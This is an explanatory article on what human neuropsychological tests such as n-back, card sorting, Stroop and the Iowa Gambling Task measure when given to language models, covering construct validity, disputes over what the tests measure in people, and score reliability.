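# What human neuropsychology tests measure when they are given to language models

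## How a test score becomes a claim about an ability

Neuropsychology studies how the brain supports thought and behaviour. Much of its evidence comes from standard tasks, such as sorting cards, repeating digits or naming the colours of printed words. A psychologist compares a person's score with other people's. Since 2023, researchers have given many of these tasks to large language models, the systems that generate text in products such as ChatGPT, and treated the scores as evidence about abilities such as working memory, the capacity to hold information for a short time while using it. Psychologists call such an ability a construct, meaning that it can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from behaviour. Decades of research support that inference for humans, but there is very little such research for language models.

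*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2023) is an early example of how the inference usually runs. Gong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the n-back task, in which letters appear one at a time and the participant reports whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. The model's scores fell clearly as n rose from 1 to 3, and human scores drop at about the same point. Gong and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT has a working memory limit of around 3, "strikingly similar to that of humans". They also suggested that the limit might come from the architecture, and that the model's low-level workings might resemble human working memory in some respects.

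The score in the basic version of this experiment summarises 3,600 one-character replies. It supports the claim that the model has a limited working memory only if several assumptions hold. The n-back task must measure working memory in people, which psychologists dispute, and must still measure it when rewritten as text for a chat program. The model must have followed the instructions rather than a similar, easier rule, and *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that it did. The replies must not have been influenced by descriptions of n-back experiments in the training text or by the input's resemblance to a test. The comparison with people must be fair. If the claim extends to the model's inner workings, similar scores must also come from similar mechanisms, although two very different systems can produce the same falling curve.

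### How the borrowing became common

*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a review first posted in 2023, named the practice and set out a research programme for it. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks rank models by how many questions they get right. The review describes machine psychology as treating a model as a participant in an experiment and using the pattern of its answers to study the process behind them. Binz and Schulz had already done this in 2023 with GPT-3, which showed some of the reasoning biases found in people.

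The inference from a test score to an ability follows the logic of experimental psychology. A system that has construct X should show behaviour Y, and a system that lacks X should show behaviour Z. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that Y may have another cause, so an experiment needs control conditions to rule out other explanations. They also note that a failure to show Y may not mean that X is missing. People make mistakes on sums they know how to do, which is why linguists since Noam Chomsky in the 1960s have distinguished competence from performance.

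Researchers also borrowed these tests because they were convenient. Tests that consist of words need little conversion, and anyone with access to a commercial model can run them, even when the developer keeps the model's internals secret. The review concentrated on reasoning biases, social interaction, language and learning. Other studies, such as *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), tested the executive functions, the processes that keep behaviour directed at a goal, which psychologists usually divide into inhibition, updating and shifting. Later papers that borrow human tests include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), which uses digit span and n-back, and *CogBattery* (2026).

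### The tests as people take them

The Stroop task began as an experiment on habits. In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) had 100 students name the colours of solid squares and, on other sheets, the ink colours of words that spelled a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. They took an average of 63.3 seconds for 100 squares and 110.3 seconds for 100 words, 74 per cent longer. In a separate experiment, students read the words and ignored the ink. The conflicting ink slowed them by only 2.3 seconds per 100 words, a difference Stroop did not consider reliable. Modern versions often compare conflicting items with matching ones ("red" in red ink), which his sheets did not contain. The score is a condition effect, the difference in time or errors between two versions of a task. Clinicians commonly interpret a large effect as a sign of weak inhibition.

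The flanker task, introduced in 1974, produces a similar conflict with single letters. The participant presses a lever on one side for H or K and on the other for S or C, with irrelevant letters next to the target. People answer more slowly when those letters are assigned to the opposite side, and more slowly still when the letters are closer together. The task's designers wanted to know how well people can ignore what is beside a target. Later versions often use arrows, and the score is again a difference between conditions.

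In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the examiner lays out four key cards and gives the participant up to 128 more, each with one to four shapes of a single colour. The participant places each card under a key card, and the examiner says only "right" or "wrong". The correct rule might be to match by colour. After ten correct placements in a row, the examiner switches to another rule, such as form, without saying so. The test ends after six completed rules or when the cards run out. *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment* (Nyhus and Barceló, 2009) traces the test to Grant and Berg, who devised it in 1948 as an index of abstract reasoning, concept formation and adjustment to changing circumstances. Brenda Milner, a neuropsychologist in Montreal, made it a clinical test of the frontal lobes in 1963. She reported that patients whose epilepsy arose in the dorsolateral prefrontal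 cortex, a part of the frontal lobes, made more perseverative errors than patients whose epilepsy arose in other areas.

A perseverative error is, roughly, a wrong answer that follows a rule after that rule has stopped working. Studies of flexibility rely heavily on this score, which is hard to compute. *An improved diagrammatic procedure* (Howlett and Moseley, 2024) explains that the participant's own errors help to set the rule that answers are scored against, and that three clear errors in a row towards another dimension can change it midway. Many scorers assume that it is always the previous correct rule, which Howlett and Moseley call a common misunderstanding. Some cards also match a key card in two ways, such as colour and number, so nobody can tell which one the participant followed. Such an ambiguous answer counts as a perseverative response only if it lies between two unambiguous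 perseverative errors and fits the same rule, so the scorer has to wait until the test is over. The manual's category of perseverative responses is wider than that of perseverative errors because it can include correct answers.

Wayne Kirchner introduced the n-back task in 1958 to compare short-term retention in younger and older adults. In the version that Kane, Conway and colleagues (2007), in *Working Memory, Attention Control, and the N-Back Task*, gave to 132 students, each letter appeared for half a second, a blank screen followed for two seconds, and the student pressed one key for a match and another for a non-match. Scorers count hits (matches reported as matches) and false alarms (non-matches reported as matches), and often combine them into a sensitivity index:

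d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone who catches 69 per cent of the matches and gives false alarms on 31 per cent of the other letters has a d′ of about 1. Plain accuracy can mislead. In Gong and colleagues' blocks, 16 of the 24 letters were non-matches, so a participant who never reported a match would be right 67 per cent of the time without remembering anything. They chose a d′ of around 1 as the sign that a model had reached its capacity, given the task's difficulty. Human studies often record speed as well. *Alcohol Use in Adolescence and Later Working Memory*, with 4,827 participants aged about 18, used d′ as its main outcome and reaction time as a supplement.

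Kane and colleagues recount that Jacobs invented the memory span test in 1887 to measure intellect. In the digit version, an examiner reads out digits at one per second and the person repeats them. The lists grow until the person fails twice at the same length. The usual score, as described in *Assessing the Relationship Between the Flicker Test and Cognitive Performance*, is the longest list correctly recalled. In a second part, the person repeats the digits in reverse. Adults manage about seven digits forwards and five backwards. Biundo, Bezdicek and colleagues (2025), in *Attention/Working Memory and Executive Function in Parkinson's Disease*, assign the forward part mainly to attention and encoding, and the backward part to working memory and mental manipulation. A result labelled only "digit span" is therefore ambiguous.

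Antoine Bechara and colleagues designed the Iowa Gambling Task in 1994 for patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes, who did well on ordinary intelligence tests but made ruinous decisions in daily life. The participant receives play money and draws 100 cards, one by one, from four decks. Two decks have large wins but even larger losses, so drawing from them repeatedly loses money overall. The other two have modest wins and produce a net gain. The participant isn't told the difference and has to learn it from the results. The usual score is the number of cards drawn from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones, often calculated for each block of 20 cards to show learning.

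Édouard Lucas published the Tower of Hanoi as a mathematical puzzle in 1883, and psychologists later adopted it to study planning and problem-solving. A stack of disks of different sizes stands on one of three pegs, and the player has to move it to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for k disks takes 2ᵏ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 and five take 31. Scorers count illegal moves and moves beyond that minimum, and sometimes record the time. Clinics often prefer the Tower of London, a related test that uses coloured balls. Biundo and colleagues recommend the Tower of London and the Iowa Gambling Task for Parkinson's patients only with caveats.

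### How a language model takes them

A language model receives a test as a prompt, which is text containing the instructions and the test material, instead of physical equipment such as levers or cards. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can process at once, including its own earlier replies.

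Gong and colleagues ran their n-back task as a conversation. The prompt explained the rule and allowed only "m" for a match and "–" for anything else, and each letter came in a separate message. Each new request in such a set-up normally includes the whole conversation so far, so the earlier letters are still in the input when the model processes the current one, whereas a student in Kane's laboratory saw each letter for half a second and then had to remember it. In digit-span tests, too, the digits stay in the model's input. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* reports forward spans above 50 for most of the models it tested and backward spans of 11 to 20. Repeating the digits in forward order is perhaps better described as copying than as remembering.

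Card sorting takes more rewriting. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) examines Centaur, a language model further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. The paper's card sorting test is a dialogue in which a line of text describes each card ("one blue cross") and the model picks one of four keys, A to D. Each card shares at most one property with any key, which rules out the ambiguous answers that complicate scoring in the human test. This report uses "adaptation" to mean a change researchers make so that a model can take a human test. This adaptation simplifies both the presentation and the scoring.

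How the software picks a token matters for the score. Its main setting is the temperature, T. If the model gives token i a raw score sᵢ, then the probability of choosing it is

p(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

Suppose that "m" leads "–" by one unit and no other token can be chosen. The software picks "m" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent at 0.5, and the figure approaches 100 per cent as T approaches 0. Gong and colleagues used a temperature of 1, so random sampling may have produced some of the wrong replies in their data even though the model had given the right answer the higher probability. Hagendorff and colleagues advise a temperature of 0 or a fixed random seed where a study needs exact reproducibility, and otherwise averages over many samples. A researcher can instead compare the probabilities of the permitted answers directly, if the developer makes them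 available. The two ways of scoring may give different results, and the review recommends trying more than one.

Reasoning written before an answer can also serve as notes, because a model computes each token from all the text before it. Hagendorff and colleagues report that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt often improves performance, and many newer models write out reasoning before they answer without being asked. In one of their n-back variants, Gong and colleagues asked for the reasoning *after* the "m" or "–", too late to help with that reply. Performance still improved on the spatial version, which uses grid positions instead of letters, possibly because each explanation stayed in the context and served as notes for later trials. An examiner who let a patient take notes during digit span would no longer be measuring digit span in the usual sense, so a study of a model has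 to report whether it let the model write out its reasoning.

### What makes a score evidence

Psychologists have long asked whether tests measure the abilities they are named after. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the named construct. Face validity, which means that a task looks like it measures the construct, is weak evidence. Psychologists disagree about the theory of validity but broadly agree on what kinds of evidence to ask for. The n-back task is a good example because Kane and colleagues set out to test its construct validity.

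A test of working memory should correlate with other tests of working memory. Kane and colleagues compared n-back with operation span, an established measure in which people check sums while memorising words. None of the eight 2-back scores correlated significantly with operation span. Two of the eight 3-back scores did, at 0.22 and 0.17, but a correlation of 0.22 means that the tests share only about 5 per cent of their variance. Most of the n-back scores were reasonably consistent from one set of blocks to another, so the weak correlations are probably not due to poor reliability, which limits how well a measure can correlate with anything else.

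The score should also be independent of abilities that the construct does not involve. Span tasks like operation span meet this requirement, since they predict performance only where working memory should matter in theory. Without this check, a high correlation is hard to interpret, because a test that correlates with everything may reflect general ability or just willingness to follow instructions.

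Finally, a useful score predicts something outside the test. N-back does better on this point. Kane and colleagues cite a study in which teachers gave lower ratings of academic performance to children with more false alarms, and another in which 2-back scores predicted disordered thinking in outpatients with schizophrenia-type diagnoses. In their own data, 3-back scores also correlated with a standard test of abstract reasoning, at 0.18 to 0.42. The task therefore seems to measure something important, though apparently not quite what span tasks measure.

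Gong and colleagues nevertheless introduced n-back as "arguably the gold-standard measure of working memory capacity", which is more than these results support. Their evidence that the score is meaningful for language models came from running the basic task on eight of them. GPT-4 did far better than the rest, and six small open models scored low and nearly alike. They took the ranking as a sign that n-back can measure a model's working memory and might reflect its general intelligence. But a more capable model is also likely to be better at following instructions and keeping to a format. The comparison included no other memory test or unrelated task that could have distinguished between these explanations.

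## What the tests measure in people is itself disputed

Psychologists largely agree on how to run n-back, card sorting, the Iowa Gambling Task and the Tower of Hanoi, but not on which ability is weak when someone scores poorly. Gong and colleagues relied on an interpretation that psychologists have never agreed on when they called n-back a gold standard. Evidence against the best-known interpretation of card sorting appeared before that interpretation was proposed.

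### Card sorting and the frontal lobes

In Milner's 1963 study, the patients with dorsolateral damage made more perseverative errors than the other groups, but about as many errors of other kinds. She concluded that they completed fewer rules because they stuck to old ones, not because their attention wandered. Nyhus and Barceló describe how later researchers interpreted their own results in light of hers and largely overlooked a 1951 study by Teuber, Battersby and Bender, who gave a version of the task to 60 people with war wounds. In that study, people with damage towards the back of the brain made more errors than those with damage at the front.

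Alvarez and Emory (2006), in *Executive Function and the Frontal Lobes*, reviewed 25 studies of card sorting after brain damage. In twelve of them, patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people. Sixteen compared frontal patients with patients whose damage lay elsewhere, and only ten of those found the frontal group worse. Alvarez and Emory then pooled the results for card sorting, the Stroop test and verbal fluency, in which people produce as many words as they can that begin with a given letter. They measured each difference between groups as an effect size:

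d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups and s is the standard deviation within the groups. Card sorting was the most sensitive to frontal damage, with a difference of 0.97 standard deviations, against 0.80 for verbal fluency and 0.30 for the Stroop test. Across the three tests, frontal patients scored 1.05 standard deviations below healthy people but only 0.57 below patients with other brain damage. If scores follow a normal curve, about 85 per cent of frontal patients would do worse than the average healthy person, and about 72 per cent would do worse than the average patient with damage elsewhere. If the groups did not differ, the figure would be 50 per cent.

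Alvarez and Emory call the tests sensitive to frontal damage but not specific to it. Damage to the frontal lobes usually lowers the score, but a low score is weak evidence of such damage. In a 1991 study of 91 patients, card sorting put only 62 per cent in the right group. A 1993 study found more perseverative errors in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, than in patients with frontal damage. Conversely, one 44-year-old patient performed exceptionally well on card sorting after losing large parts of both frontal lobes.

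*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Sensitivity of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Demakis, 2003) provides the best evidence for the traditional view. It compared patients with frontal damage to patients with damage further back, and the frontal group did significantly worse on every score except non-perseverative errors. That result supports Milner's pattern for groups, but it doesn't show that the test can locate damage in one person, because two groups can differ reliably on average even when most of their members' scores overlap.

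"Frontal damage" is also a crude standard for validating a test. Kwak (2025), in *Rethinking neuropsychological test validity in dementia assessment*, points out that patients under this label differ widely in the location and extent of their injuries. Alvarez and Emory object that the standard is circular, because psychologists called certain abilities "frontal" when frontal patients did badly on certain tests, and then validated the tests by their sensitivity to frontal damage. They would instead judge a test of executive function by how well it captures the processes in question and the behaviour that depends on them, wherever in the brain those processes occur. They also suggest that if executive functions coordinate many parts of the brain, damage to any of those parts could disrupt them, so the tests would not be specific to frontal damage.

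Imaging of healthy people fits that explanation. Nyhus and Barceló describe a 2006 experiment in which 12 people did four versions of a card-sorting test in a scanner. In one version they took the standard test, in another they were warned when the rule was about to change, in a third they were told the rule before every card, and in the last they only matched identical cards. Comparing the harder versions with the easier ones linked different regions to complex control, noticing errors and shifting attention, and several of those regions lay outside the frontal lobes. However, this kind of scan is too slow to separate the response to feedback from the response to the next card.

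There is now fairly little dispute about the anatomy. *Does the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test Measure Prefrontal Function?* (Barceló, 2001) noted warnings against reading the scores as direct markers of frontal damage, and the test's American norms include one. Nyhus and Barceló conclude that shifting between rules may require an intact dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but that this region alone is not enough to complete the test.

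### What a sorting error reflects

Even leaving the brain aside, it is unclear which mental process an error reflects. A participant has to work out a rule from the examiner's feedback, keep it in mind over many cards, notice when it stops working and then give it up. An error can come from any of these steps or from something else.

Suppose each card matches a key card by colour, form or number, but never by two of these at once. The examiner switches the rule from colour to form, the participant sorts by colour once more, and the examiner says "wrong". Nobody could have avoided this error. The rule could now be form or number, and the participant has to guess. Half the time the guess will be number, which is also wrong. Nyhus and Barceló call this second mistake an efficient error, because it is a sensible step in finding the new rule. Over the five switches of a complete test, a participant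 who reasons perfectly would make two or three efficient errors on average, which traditional scoring counts as non-perseverative errors.

The same category includes what Nyhus and Barceló call distraction errors, in which the participant has found the rule and then loses it. These do indicate a failure, so adding the two kinds of error together mixes good reasoning with bad. The two kinds occur in different proportions in healthy people and frontal patients, and are associated with different patterns of brain activity. The standard manual scores loss of the rule separately, but only after five or more correct answers in a row, so it misses many of the losses that occur soon after a switch, which are common even in healthy young adults.

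Perseverative errors are nearly as hard to interpret. Someone may repeat an old rule because they can't suppress the habit, or because they didn't register the feedback. Barceló and his colleagues built a simplified version, the Madrid Card Sorting Test, in which tones tell the participant to switch or repeat the rule. They recorded the brain's electrical responses and found that tones signalling a switch produced responses similar to those produced by unexpected, meaningless sounds. Nyhus and Barceló think this may help explain why damage to one region can cause both perseveration and losing track of the rule. On their account, the same network handles any surprising event that might call for a new rule.

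The test's format can also change what it measures. *Computerized versus manual versions of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (2023) compared the two versions in typically developing children and in children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Both groups scored better with a human examiner and physical cards. Working memory and inhibition contributed to scores on the computer version, while a different ability contributed to scores on the manual version. The study's explanation is that talking face to face helps children cope with an unfamiliar and uncertain task. The cards, rules and feedback were nominally the same, so the change of medium alone seems to have altered the mix of abilities the test measured.

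### N-back and the other working memory tests

Kane and colleagues found little or no relation between n-back and operation span in their students. In 2013 Thomas Redick and Dakota Lindsey pooled the studies that had given people both n-back and complex span tasks, the family of tests that includes operation span. The average correlation was also weak, at about 0.20, so the two kinds of test share about 4 per cent of their variance. Redick and Lindsey concluded that researchers can't use them interchangeably.

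Span tasks require people to produce the items themselves, in order, while n-back only requires them to judge an item in front of them, and a vague sense of having seen it recently is often enough. Careful designers include lures to catch this strategy. These are items that match a recent one in the wrong position. In a 3-back task with the letters B, K, R, K, the last K feels familiar, but it matches the letter two places back, so the correct answer is "no match". A "3-back" score may therefore mostly measure familiarity if the test has few lures, or mostly measure the ability to resist familiarity if it has many.

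The weak correlation could mean that n-back is a poor measure of working memory, or that "working memory" covers several abilities and each test measures some of them. In Kane's data, 3-back scores were linked to abstract reasoning, which is a reason not to dismiss the task altogether. Gong and colleagues interpreted n-back as a measure of capacity, the number of items a person can hold, but this link doesn't show that it is one.

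### Knowledge and feeling in the Iowa Gambling Task

Alvarez and Emory present the Iowa Gambling Task as an attempt to measure real-life decision-making, including sensitivity to later consequences. The best-known interpretation of the task adds the claim that the body helps make the choice.

In 1997 Antoine Bechara and colleagues measured how much players sweated during the game, and paused it regularly to ask what they knew. Before healthy players could explain what was wrong with the bad decks, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat more when about to draw from them. Patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes did not sweat more before these draws. Some eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept drawing from them. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious bodily signals guide good decisions before conscious knowledge can. This was evidence for the somatic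 marker hypothesis, Antonio Damasio's theory that bodily responses linked to past outcomes steer later choices.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the evidence in 2004. They suspected that broad questions about the game had missed much of what players knew, so they asked detailed questions about each deck. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough knowledge to explain their choices, so there was no reason to assume that unconscious signals had guided the healthy players. Bechara and colleagues replied that their theory doesn't require the signals to be unconscious, and pointed again to the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. With this reply they defended the theory but gave up the most striking interpretation of the test, that the guidance is unconscious. A good score may simply show that a player has learned the payoffs and can describe them.

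Another problem concerns the healthy players who serve as the standard. In the usual payoff scheme, one of the bad decks pays 100 on every card but includes one loss of 1,250 in every ten cards, for a net loss of 250. One of the good decks pays 50 on every card and includes one loss of 250 in every ten, for a net gain of 250. Both decks are pleasant to draw from most of the time, because nine cards out of ten carry no loss. A player who likes rare losses and draws equally from these two decks scores zero on the usual measure, which is good draws minus bad ones.

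Many healthy people seem to play somewhat like this. Helen Steingroever and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2013 and analysed eight data sets from healthy participants. These participants often preferred the decks with infrequent losses, including the bad one, and their choices varied greatly from person to person. Players who explore first and then settle on the best deck should switch less as the game goes on, but these participants didn't. Because so many healthy people score low, it is hard to call a low score a deficit.

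### Planning or conflict in the Tower of Hanoi

Patients with frontal damage do badly on the Tower of Hanoi, but this may not mean that they can't plan. Psychologists had inferred that they couldn't, because a player who doesn't think ahead soon gets stuck. In 1995 Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman compared such patients with healthy people. The patients did worse, but Goel and Grafman proposed that they had trouble with moves that seem to go the wrong way, not with planning.

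Such moves arise when a small disk already sits on the peg where the whole tower has to end up, but a larger disk must go underneath it. The player has to take the small disk off again, so the overall goal conflicts with the immediate goal of having disks on the right peg. People who can't bring themselves to undo apparent progress will fail here however well they plan. Goel and Grafman therefore interpret the patients' errors as a failure to resolve this conflict, which is closer to inhibition than to looking ahead.

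Players can also succeed without much planning. To move a tower of k disks, a player can move the top k − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the k − 1 disks on top of it. The same recipe works for each smaller tower. A player who knows it has to remember unfinished steps but doesn't have to search for a solution. The usual score is the number of extra moves, which can't show whether a player planned badly or lost track halfway through the recipe. Clinicians also can't assume that the related Tower of London measures the same thing. Alvarez and Emory cite a 1997 study of the two towers, among others, for correlations below 0.40 between executive tests.

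### Task impurity and the search for common factors

All four disputes arise from what psychologists call task impurity, meaning that every test score also reflects processes other than the one the test is meant to measure. This is a particular problem for executive functions, because they control other processes and tests can measure them only through those processes. A person can't show flexibility in card sorting without seeing the shapes and remembering the last card. Alvarez and Emory note that weak perception, attention or memory can therefore produce a poor score on an executive test even when the executive function is intact.

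Tests that measure executive function should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of other abilities. In a 1997 study by John Duncan and colleagues, which Alvarez and Emory cite, the median correlation was 0.26 among four executive tests and 0.29 between those tests and five non-executive ones.

Akira Miyake, Naomi Friedman and colleagues proposed the most influential remedy in 2000. They did not look for a pure test of each function. They gave people several impure tests of it and extracted statistically what the tests had in common. Each score is treated as the sum of a shared part and a private part:

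xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the score on test i, and F is the latent variable, the unobserved ability that the tests share. The loading λᵢ is the strength of the link between F and the score, and eᵢ is everything specific to that test, including measurement error. If the scores are standardised and the eᵢ terms are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so two tests with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.42. The method estimates the loadings from many such correlations.

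Miyake and colleagues measured each of three functions with three simple tasks. The functions were shifting between tasks, updating the contents of working memory, and inhibiting a dominant response. The latent variables for these functions were moderately correlated but distinct, and most psychologists who divide executive functions this way still cite the study. Alvarez and Emory add that tests aimed at the same function correlated more highly than tests aimed at different ones, which would have been hard to predict from Duncan's figures. Among more complex tests, Miyake and colleagues found that card sorting depended mainly on shifting and the Tower of Hanoi mainly on inhibition. The Tower of Hanoi result fits Goel and Grafman's account better than the planning account.

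A latent variable is estimated from a group of tests, so a single card-sorting score still mixes shifting with everything else that affects performance. Naming the variable also requires interpretation. The statistics show that some tests share something, and a researcher then decides to call it inhibition, even though the tests may also all depend on speed.

### Twenty-three tests in one sample

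A much larger study shows how often tests meant to measure the same ability fail to correlate. The Consortium for Neuropsychiatric Phenomics, a research programme in Los Angeles, gave 23 tests to 1,059 community volunteers and 137 patients with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or ADHD. Dean, Pochon and colleagues (2024), in *Convergent Validity of Experimental Cognitive Tests in a Large Community Sample*, used the results to check whether each test correlates with others that should measure something similar. The battery included none of the four tests discussed above, but it did include several closely related ones.

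Dean and colleagues had to leave five tests out of the main analysis because they had so little in common with the rest. One was the stop-signal task, in which people press a key quickly unless a tone signals them to stop. Miyake and colleagues had used a version of it, along with the Stroop task, to define inhibition. Another was a reversal learning task, which resembles card sorting. People learn from feedback which of two patterns is correct, and then the correct answer changes without warning. The reversal task's strongest correlation with any other test was 0.10. Dean and colleagues tried several alternative scores for the five tests, and none did better.

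| Pair of tests | What the pair should share | Size of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Digit span and letter–number sequencing | Working memory | 0.71 |
| Digit span and vocabulary | Little beyond general ability | 0.49 |
| Digit span and verbal capacity | Working memory | 0.44 |
| Spatial capacity and spatial manipulation | Spatial working memory | 0.24 |
| Stop-signal and Stroop | Inhibition | 0.17 |
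| Reversal learning and task switching | Flexibility | 0.10 |

The table gives correlations that Dean and colleagues report for the whole sample. Digit span correlates slightly more with a vocabulary test than with the verbal capacity task, in which people see a set of letters and then say whether a single letter was in it. Like n-back, the verbal capacity task requires recognition rather than recall, yet it correlates with digit span at 0.44. The difference between recognition and recall therefore probably can't explain by itself why n-back and span tasks correlate so weakly.

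Dean and colleagues found that the remaining 18 tests formed three groups in half of the volunteers, and confirmed the grouping in the other half. One group combined working memory with verbal abilities, another contained timed tests of inhibitory control, and the third was mostly memory tests. This is evidence that several of the memory tests measure what their designers intended, but the evidence for the inhibition tests is weaker. Those tests grouped together when they were scored by average reaction time on conflicting items, which also depends on how fast a person is in general. When Dean and colleagues subtracted the time on easier items to isolate inhibition, each score correlated below 0.20 with every other test, including the other inhibition tests.

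Weak correlations can also be read more favourably. *Clinical functional and intertask correlations of measures* reports on four tasks built to isolate single processes for research on schizophrenia. In more than 100 patients and more than 73 healthy people, the main scores barely correlated, and the researchers took this as a sign that the tasks measure separate abilities. A test that isolates one narrow process should correlate weakly with tests of other processes, but so would a test that measures mostly noise. Researchers can distinguish the two by giving a second test of the same process and checking whether the results agree. The stop-signal and Stroop tasks would be such a pair if inhibition were a single ability, but their correlation was 0.17.

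A test can also be useful when it is unclear what it measures. Patients and volunteers differed by a small to medium amount on the stop-signal task, even though its scores were only weakly related to the other measures. Something in the score is sensitive to psychiatric illness or to its effects on how people approach a test, but Dean and colleagues could not identify it.

### When the groupings depend on the people

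Even a well-supported grouping of tests may hold only for the kind of people whose scores produced it. Bilder, Widaman and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Construct Identification in the Neuropsychological Battery*, using records from four American clinics. For executive functions, they compared 535 patients with 890 healthy people whose results the publisher had used to set the norms. The tests were a Stroop-type test, a verbal fluency test and trail making, in which people connect numbered or lettered circles in order.

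Bilder and colleagues tested two ways of organising the scores. One grouped them by test, so that all the trail-making scores went together. The other took the scores that involve inhibition or switching from all three tests and put them in a separate group. They compared the two using the Tucker–Lewis index, a measure of fit on which 0.95 or more counts as good. The version with an inhibition and switching group fitted better in patients (0.990 against 0.975) but worse in healthy people (0.89 against 0.942). Healthy people's scores therefore grouped by test, and a separate ability to inhibit and switch appeared only in patients.

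Brain disorders could well have this effect, since they may damage one ability and spare another that normally rises and falls with it. However, the patients' inhibition and switching factor had a loading of 0.989 on the general factor behind all the scores, so it was almost impossible to distinguish from overall performance. The Consortium's three groups, by contrast, fitted its patients acceptably, though less well than its volunteers, with a Tucker–Lewis index of 0.90 against 0.93. Researchers therefore have to check whether groupings change with the population, though the evidence doesn't show that they always do.

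Language models differ from healthy people far more than any clinic's patients do. They have no frontal lobes, so researchers can't use half a century of lesion studies to interpret their card-sorting errors. A model that keeps sorting by colour after the rule changes to form may be unable to drop the old rule, or it may have failed to interpret the feedback "wrong". The total score doesn't distinguish these explanations in people, and testing a model instead adds no evidence that would. A researcher who reports the result as poor flexibility assumes one side of the dispute about what the test measures in people.

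## Why a strong effect can be a poor measure of ability

The Stroop effect appears in almost everyone and is easy to reproduce, but its size in one person is a fairly poor guide to how that person compares with others. When Dean and colleagues subtracted people's times on easier items to isolate inhibition, the resulting scores barely correlated with anything. This may be partly because the tests don't share an ability, but the subtraction itself also weakens correlations.

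### The reliability paradox

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, trace the problem to two meanings of "reliable". Experimenters call an effect reliable when it appears in nearly every study. The Stroop effect easily meets that standard. When one project repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories, every attempt at the Stroop effect succeeded. Psychologists who study differences between people call a score reliable when it ranks the same individuals in the same way on a second occasion. They often measure this with the intraclass correlation:

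ICC = V(people) / [V(people) + V(error) + V(sessions)]

V(people) is the variance between individuals, V(error) is the variance from random changes in their scores, and V(sessions) is the variance from changes that affect everyone, such as practice. If people hardly differ, the ICC is low even when the error is small. The same uniformity helps experimenters, because an effect that varies little from person to person is easy to detect in a small sample.

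In two studies, Hedge and colleagues gave students the Stroop and flanker tasks twice, three weeks apart. Each study had about 50 students in the analysis and 240 trials per condition.

| Reaction-time score | ICC, first study | ICC, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop, matching items | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Stroop, conflicting items | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Stroop effect (difference) | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Flanker, matching items | 0.74 | 0.69 |
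| Flanker, conflicting items | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Flanker effect (difference) | 0.40 | 0.57 |

By common conventions, a reliability of 0.6 is good and 0.8 is excellent. The differences between response times were less reliable than the times themselves, even though their measurement error was no larger. In the first study, the typical error was 15 milliseconds for a student's flanker effect and 24 milliseconds for the time on matching items, but the students' flanker effects were so similar that an error of 15 milliseconds was enough to change their order. The same students' scores on an impulsiveness questionnaire had reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.89, so the lower reliability on the tasks was due more to the tasks than to the students.

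A standard formula shows what subtraction does. If scores in the two conditions have equal variances and unrelated errors, the reliability of the difference is

r_D = (r̄ − r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂)

where r̄ is the mean of the two reliabilities and r₁₂ is the correlation between the conditions. With reliabilities of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.80, r_D is 0.10 / 0.20, or 0.50. To see why, give each condition a variance of 1, of which 0.1 is error. Most of the true differences between people are common to both conditions and cancel out, which leaves a difference score with a variance of only 0.4. The errors don't cancel. They add up to 0.2, half of what remains. If the correlation were 0.90, the difference would contain nothing but error.

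Stroop scores, which subtract response times on matching items from those on conflicting items, are prone to low reliability because people who are quick on one kind are usually quick on the other. Other difference scores are more reliable. Rey-Mermet, Haaf and colleagues cite a median reliability of 0.82 for the extra time people need when they switch between tasks, in *How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control?* Dropping the subtraction would make many scores more reliable, but general speed would influence them again.

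Unreliable scores can still reveal differences between groups if the groups are far enough apart. But *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) argues that reliability matters for comparing groups too, contrary to the common claim that it matters only for comparing individuals. Measurement error widens the spread of scores within each group, so the gap between the groups looks smaller relative to that spread.

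### Is inhibition one ability?

If the Stroop and flanker tasks both measure a general ability to inhibit, people with small Stroop effects should also have small flanker effects. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) lists correlations from twelve publications, ranging from −0.05 to 0.23.

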